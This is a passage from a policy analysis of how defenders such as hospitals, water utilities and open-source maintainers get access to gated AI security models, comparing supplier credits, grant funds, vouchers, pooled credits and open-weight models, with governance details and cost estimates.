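The Internet Governance Project, the Georgia Tech group that criticised Glasswing as a club, sees political gatekeeping in the government's role. Plenty in the June episode supports this view. The order was secret, the evidence was unpublished, and people lost access because of their nationality rather than their conduct. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled the company out.

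The later request to OpenAI makes a personal grudge a less convincing explanation, though it is also consistent with a government that wants more control over every developer. There is no public evidence that officials picked the trusted partners for political reasons. But while the list and the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot rule it out, and an honest official cannot disprove it.

The evidence is mixed on the group's other complaint, that officials are slower than companies. The US government approved some American defenders in 14 days, and Anthropic aims to process applications for its middle tier in about the same time. ENISA waited three months, but the US government was only partly responsible for the delay.

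Some critics would keep a government role but change who holds it. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The benchmark tests could stay classified under either proposal. A published rule could, for example, let licensed hospitals apply through their state health department and require an answer within ten days.

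### What other countries can do

Chatham House, a British think tank, asks what other countries can do, and in June they could do very little. The EU is a much larger customer than any hospital, but ENISA had to wait for the order to end and then for a version that was no longer the newest. By September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. According to an insider cited by Techzine, Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

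Allies still have some access. In December, the same British institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the model's safeguards switched off. It is unclear whether allies can rely on this kind of arrangement. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify as trusted partners, and in October Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them.

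The EU's legal powers do little to secure European access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model in Europe, but it can't compel a company to offer a model there or compel the US government to allow it. A threat to restrict American models might win concessions from a supplier that wants European customers, but carrying it out would also take those models away from European hospitals.

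Repairs to American software still reach defenders abroad, so a hospital in Lyon gets the same Firefox update as one in Ohio. But these repairs don't cover French hospital software that no American company sells or uses. To search that software for flaws, someone in Europe needs either access to a capable model or an open-weight model good enough for the job.

The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for regular access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, built with the Commission's research centre and due by the end of 2026. The platform should address one reasonable objection suppliers have, that a foreign agency might let a dangerous model leak. Anthropic would still have to agree to put a model on it, and a new export order could stop Anthropic from doing so.

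## Can someone other than the supplier decide who gets the compute?

Like the European testing platform, an arrangement can be independent of suppliers in one way and depend on them in another, so it helps to ask four questions:

- Who pays?
- Who selects the recipients?
- Whose models and machines do the recipients use?
- Who can withdraw access?

Suppose a charity gives a hospital $10,000 to spend on GPT-6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's gated models. The charity chooses the hospital and pays, but OpenAI has to approve the hospital, and either OpenAI or the US government can end its access later. If the hospital uses the money to hire an engineer instead, no supplier can block or end the arrangement.

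The table applies the questions to one supplier's credits and seven alternatives. Three of the alternatives already exist. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), both part of the Linux Foundation, pay for open-source security, and the Common Good Cyber Fund supports non-profits that do security work. Operation Patchlight is a 2025 plan for the US government. The last three are general designs that a government, a charity or a group of companies could adopt.

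| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Whose models and machines | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's credits | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier's or its cloud partner's | The supplier or its government |
| Alpha-Omega | Mostly AI and cloud companies | A team drawn mainly from Microsoft, AWS and Google | Whatever the recipient buys | Alpha-Omega can stop the money; suppliers can stop their models |
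| OpenSSF | Member companies | A technical council, then the general manager | Whatever the recipient buys | The Linux Foundation controls the money; suppliers can stop their models |
| Common Good Cyber Fund | Funders including a charity and the Internet Society | The Internet Society's grant-making arm | Whatever the recipient buys | The fund can stop the money; suppliers can stop their models |
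| Operation Patchlight | Government, charities and companies | CISA, or a body acting for it, accredits recipients | Mostly the AI companies' | The companies or the US government |
| Vouchers | Any funder | The funder | Any participating supplier's | Each supplier, for its own models only |
| Pooled credits | Several suppliers | An outside panel | The participating suppliers' | Each supplier, for its own models only |
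| Open-weight models | Government or members | Whoever runs the service | Published models on public or rented machines | Whoever runs the machines |

### Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF

Alpha-Omega began in February 2022 with money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and its backers now include Anthropic, OpenAI and the bank Citi. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts that year's grants at almost $4.5 million, and OpenSSF reports that Alpha-Omega gave $5.8 million to 14 projects in 2025. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from seven AI and cloud companies, counting GitHub and Google DeepMind separately from their owners.

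Alpha-Omega does not rank projects by importance because its leaders doubt that anyone can measure whether Python matters more than Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. They treat both as critical. Among critical projects, they look for "shovel readiness" (work can start soon) and for places where one improvement protects many users. They have had the most lasting results from funding a trusted person to work on security, such as a full-time developer at the Python Software Foundation. They also fund audits, experiments and the repositories from which programmers download packages.

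The preference for readiness comes partly from experience. In 2024 Alpha-Omega paid for scans of more than 9,000 projects, which led to reports of just over 70 flaws and other bugs. Volunteers on smaller projects made it clear they didn't want more work, and the annual report concluded that "adding money isn't a quick fix". But the preference puts a library with two volunteers at a disadvantage against a foundation that can hire an engineer next month.

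Alpha-Omega now handles applications in a 12-week cycle. It takes short forms in the first month, helps promising applicants write a plan in the second, and decides on grants and pays them in the third. Recipients publish monthly reports on their work, so outsiders can learn much more about these grants than about OpenAI's credits.

Alpha-Omega lists seven people on its leadership team. Two work for Microsoft, two for AWS and one for Google. The other two are a co-founder who now works as a consultant and a former head of the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund for open-source software. None of the seven works for Anthropic or OpenAI. Up to the end of 2024, when the team was smaller, its members had made every significant decision unanimously. If they still work this way, any one of the three companies could probably block a grant.

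AWS presents this influence as an advantage, because the companies can work with maintainers to direct money to the most critical projects. Alpha-Omega's description of its application process doesn't mention conflicts of interest. The notes of its public meetings begin with an antitrust warning, which is meant to stop competitors from colluding and wouldn't prevent Google's representative from supporting a grant for software that Google depends on.

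This conflict is less serious than it would be with private goods, because a Python fix that Google wants also protects a hospital. Any bias would show in which projects go unfunded. No cloud company depends on the billing program that a volunteer maintains for 60 rural utilities, so none has a commercial reason to argue for funding it.

OpenSSF has more formal rules. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets each premier member appoint someone to the governing board. Premier membership costs $250,000 a year, or $270,000 for companies new to the Linux Foundation. The other paying companies elect between one and three board members. Non-profits and universities join free, but the board chooses their one representative. Contributors to OpenSSF's projects elect another board member.

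The charter states that company representatives on the board represent their employers, and board meetings are normally private. It limits companies under common ownership to two votes between them, and defines common ownership as owning more than half the voting shares. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the charter would treat the two companies as unrelated if both had seats.

OpenSSF's board controls the budget, but a technical council of nine judges individual funding requests. Contributors elect six members and the board appoints three. The council's meetings are normally open, and no group of related companies can hold more than two seats. OpenSSF's general manager gives final approval, and the Linux Foundation has final authority over how OpenSSF uses its funds. Companies therefore have less control over a particular grant than at Alpha-Omega. But only projects that OpenSSF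 has already accepted as its own can apply, which excludes most libraries.

Neither body controls the suppliers' main credit programmes. OpenSSF's *Empowering Open Source Security with Scalable Infrastructure* (2026), by an AWS employee, promotes AWS credits for open-source projects but says that AWS runs the programme independently. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, but did not name an outside body to choose the recipients. If Anthropic's profit margin is 80%, those credits would cost it about $7 million, roughly Alpha-Omega's annual budget. Giving Alpha-Omega that amount in cash would have nearly doubled its budget, including for wages, but Anthropic would have had to share the choice of recipients with its competitors.

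### The Common Good Cyber Fund

The Common Good Cyber Fund depends less on AI suppliers. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open and secure internet, launched the grant programme with a group of security non-profits (Internet Society, *The Organizations on the Front Lines of a Safer Internet*, 2026). The fund's backers include the Internet Society itself and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of Craigslist's founder, neither of which sells AI models.

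The Internet Society Foundation, the society's grant-making arm, handles the applications. According to its *Common Good Cyber Fund Grant Program Information Session* (2026), it made 370 grants worth $19.9 million in 2025, so it already has the staff and systems for this work. After a pilot in late 2025, it took applications from non-profits worldwide for six weeks in the summer of 2026. It planned to award at least $3.5 million in about 15 two-year grants (Internet Society Foundation, 2026). Each grant would average about $117,000 a year, enough for roughly one engineer and a modest AI bill.

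The grants are for non-profits that protect civil society or the internet's core systems. The Internet Society Foundation's *Common Good Cyber Fund* lists the kinds of work it supports, including detecting and responding to threats, sharing warnings and training front-line defenders. A town's waterworks couldn't apply, but a non-profit that monitors networks for many small charities might be eligible.

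The fund may have conflicts of interest of its own. The non-profits that helped launch it work in the same field as its applicants, so it needs rules to stop them from favoring themselves or their partners. It is also very small. OpenAI wants defenders to use $5.5 million in credits every day, which is more than the fund's minimum for two years.

### Operation Patchlight

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote Operation Patchlight for IFP in August 2025. The plan proposes that the US government organise a national effort to use AI to find and repair software flaws. The plan's two parts are called "Fix" and "Empower".

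Under "Fix", the government would persuade AI companies to give important open-source maintainers early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. IFP leaves open whether companies would provide credits or premium accounts, or use unreleased models to search code that others recommend. Non-profits would receive $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. They could spend this on compute and on people to choose projects, check findings and patches, and contact maintainers.

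"Empower" is meant for operators of essential services such as hospitals and power plants. Brundage cites an estimate that hospital equipment takes 491 days on average to receive critical security updates. The government would spend $1 billion on quick grants to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for these operators. Adding the $1.4 billion for open-source work brings the total to $2.4 billion over three years, which could come from government, charities and industry.

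AI companies would also provide free or discounted AI worth at least $1 billion a year for five years. That is $5 billion at list price, but at an 80% margin it would cost the companies about $1 billion in total. Brundage hopes every system administrator at a hospital or power plant could then have an AI assistant that prepares updates and suggests changes when a patch conflicts with other software.

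CISA, or another body on its behalf, would accredit recipients through a "lightweight process", so the companies wouldn't decide who counts as a genuine defender. But the plan doesn't say who would choose among accredited organisations if there weren't enough credits for all of them, for example if CISA accredited 50,000 and the companies' credits were enough for 5,000. If the companies chose, they could give most of the credits to accredited banks they want as customers.

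#### What has happened since

Companies have done much of what the Patchlight plan asks of them, but on their own terms. Project Glasswing provided early access, and *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that its donations included $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. OpenAI has promised $1 billion, as much as the companies would contribute in a full year under Patchlight. However, OpenAI's commitment lasts six months rather than Patchlight's five years, and OpenAI chooses the recipients itself.

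The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse does some of the coordination that Brundage wanted. Companies and industry groups have also formed coalitions. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five within about two months, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Lightwell. IBM and Red Hat have backed Lightwell with $5 billion, but it focuses on the needs of Red Hat's business customers.

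In March, companies gave $12.5 million for labour, about 4% of the $300 million that Patchlight proposed for open-source security in 2026. Maintainers need more money for labour now than when Brundage wrote. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70.

#### Could CISA accredit recipients?

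CISA could probably afford the accreditation itself. Spending an hour checking each of the 45,000 smallest American water systems would take 25 employees a year. At $150,000 per employee, that would cost $3.75 million, less than 0.2% of a $2 billion budget.

Finding those employees may be harder. The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026) reports that layoffs had already weakened CISA by April 2026, when the administration proposed cutting its budget by $707 million to just over $2 billion. Congress had been prepared to give it about $2.6 billion. The proposal would also close the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which helps CISA work with outside organisations. The proposal was a request to Congress, which had rejected large cuts to cyber funding before.

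CISA could delegate the checks, as Patchlight allows. MS-ISAC already knows thousands of public bodies, and state health departments already license hospitals. But CISA ended its agreement with MS-ISAC's parent organisation in 2025, so it would have to rebuild that relationship before delegating checks to MS-ISAC.

### Cash or vouchers

A funder could let defenders choose their own supplier. It would publish its criteria, select recipients and give each a voucher for a fixed sum. A recipient could spend the voucher with any participating AI company, cloud provider or security firm, which would then bill the funder. Cash would work much the same way, but the funder would have to check afterwards how the recipient spent it.

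Vouchers reduce lock-in because a recipient who dislikes one model can spend the rest of the money on another. If the funder allows it, vouchers can also pay for labour, which matters more to a two-person utility than the choice of model.

Vouchers cost the giver more than credits do, because a voucher fund pays full price for tokens unless it negotiates a discount. OpenAI's half-price rate for governments suggests it might agree to one. At half price, a $50,000 voucher would buy tokens with a list price of $100,000. If OpenAI's margin at list price is 80%, those tokens would cost it $20,000 to supply, and it would still earn $30,000.

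The main danger is that recipients will buy the wrong things. A utility without security staff can't easily tell a good monitoring service from a bad one, and a salesperson who knows the utility has $10,000 to spend will quote that amount. The utility could end up with a system whose alerts nobody reads.

The best remedy is to let small organisations buy together. If 200 utilities each received $10,000, their rural water association could hire experts, compare suppliers and negotiate one contract worth $2 million. The utilities would depend on the association's judgement, but they already know the association and could replace its managers if the service was poor.

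### Pooled credits under an outside panel

Suppliers could keep giving credits but let someone else distribute them. Several companies would put credits into a common pool, and a panel would publish criteria and choose recipients. The panel's members would come from utilities, open-source projects and security research, and none would be employed by a donor. Recipients could then pick any supplier that still had credits in the pool.

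The AI Safety Fund is a partial precedent. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the four companies and several charities provided more than $10 million for research, and the independent Meridian Institute managed the fund at first. Competing AI companies can therefore agree to fund something jointly and let an outsider manage it. But they gave money for research, and the amount was much smaller than the value of the credits that companies now promise to defenders.

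At an 80% margin, a pool of $25 million in credits would cost suppliers only $5 million. But the panel would need cash to pay its staff. More than 91% of donations to Alpha-Omega reach its recipients, so its overheads are below 9%. If the panel needed 9% of the pool's face value, someone would have to provide $2.25 million in cash.

The panel would stay independent only as long as its donors tolerated its decisions. If one company provided 60% of the credits and disliked the panel's choices, it could stop donating the next year, and members might avoid upsetting it for that reason. Companies could prevent this by committing credits for three years in a binding contract, with no company providing more than a third. They might refuse these terms, but a refusal would at least show how much they value choosing the recipients themselves.

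Neither a panel nor a voucher fund can overrule a supplier's checks on who may use a gated model, but Anthropic has begun to offer a partial solution. In August it announced that it was building Mythos 5 into other companies' security products, whose users receive a patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. It approves the product's maker, so a panel could give a utility a subscription without asking Anthropic to vet the utility. Anthropic could still withdraw the model from the product.

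### Open-weight models on shared machines

With an open-weight model, no supplier has to approve the users. A public body or an association can download the model's parameters, run them on public or rented machines and offer the service to its members. The developer may stop publishing new versions, but it can't take back the copy. An association with a copy could have kept working during the June 2026 suspension, although a court or government could still order it to stop.

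The computing can be affordable. By the earlier estimate, reading the network records of America's 45,000 smallest water systems with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 970 H100 chips running all year. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $25.5 million, or $570 per system.

The service also needs analysts. If each utility had one alert a month that took an analyst 15 minutes, one analyst could serve about 500 utilities, and 90 could serve them all. At $150,000 each, the 90 analysts would cost $13.5 million a year and bring the total to about $870 per utility per year. The number of alerts is invented, and the estimate leaves out the cost of connecting each network, which could easily exceed all the other costs in the first year.

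The main weakness is that open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of the lag would put open-weight models roughly level with Mythos Preview in December 2026. But a single figure is a poor guide to the lag on any particular security task, and progress since April has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected partners in June, always failed a UK AI Security Institute network test that GPT-6.2 Astra always passed. An open-weight model eight months behind the best would therefore probably fail that test, and a defender who relied on it could miss weaknesses that an attacker with a newer model would find.

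The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters less for routine monitoring, so a shared service could run an open-weight model all day and pay to use a closed one for difficult cases and yearly tests. If a supplier or a government cut off access to the closed model, the monitoring would continue.

### $25 million as credits and as vouchers

OpenAI's offer through AWS provides $25 million as one supplier's credits. With the same sum, a charity could, for example, spend 9% on administration and divide the remaining $22.75 million into $10,000 vouchers valid for two years.

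| | Credits through AWS | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 500, at $50,000 each | 2,275, at $10,000 each |
| Who can apply | AWS customers in essential services | Essential services and open-source projects, with any cloud provider or none |
| What they can buy | Qualifying OpenAI models | Any participating supplier's models, security services or an engineer's time |
| At expiry | Unused credits lapse on 31 March 2027 | Unused money returns to the fund |

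A water utility without an AWS account would have to open one to apply for the credits, and OpenAI would have to approve the application. Even then, the utility would probably use only about $5,000 of the $50,000 before the deadline. With a $10,000 voucher, it could pay an engineer $3,000 to spend a week changing default passwords and connecting its network to a small model. A year of monitoring would cost $3,650, and the remaining $3,350 would pay for about 45 hours of help with the alerts.

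Two volunteers who maintain a code library would not normally count as an essential service, so they could not apply for the AWS credits. A voucher would let them hire a programmer at $75 an hour to repair flaws with AI-drafted patches. By the earlier estimate, each repair would require an hour and a half of the programmer's time and one $6.72 draft, about $119 in total, so $10,000 would pay for about 84 repairs. Without the drafts, each repair would take two hours, and $10,000 would pay for about 67.

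A security vendor with its own engineers would prefer the credits, as long as it uses AWS and has OpenAI's approval. It could spend all $50,000 searching its customers' code before the end of March and wouldn't need help with the results.

When the credits expire, OpenAI saves the cost of every token that recipients haven't used, so it loses nothing by setting a short deadline. If a fifth of the voucher money went unspent, the fund would get back $4.55 million, enough for another 455 vouchers. With either credits or vouchers, utilities that wanted to continue monitoring would have to pay for it themselves, but vouchers would give them two years to find the money.

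Vouchers cost the giver far more than credits do. If 500 small utilities received the AWS credits and each used $5,000, OpenAI's cost at an 80% margin would be about $500,000. Vouchers for the same utilities would cost $5 million before administration. A supplier that can announce $25 million in help at so little expense has no commercial reason to switch to vouchers, so a government or a charity would probably have to fund them.
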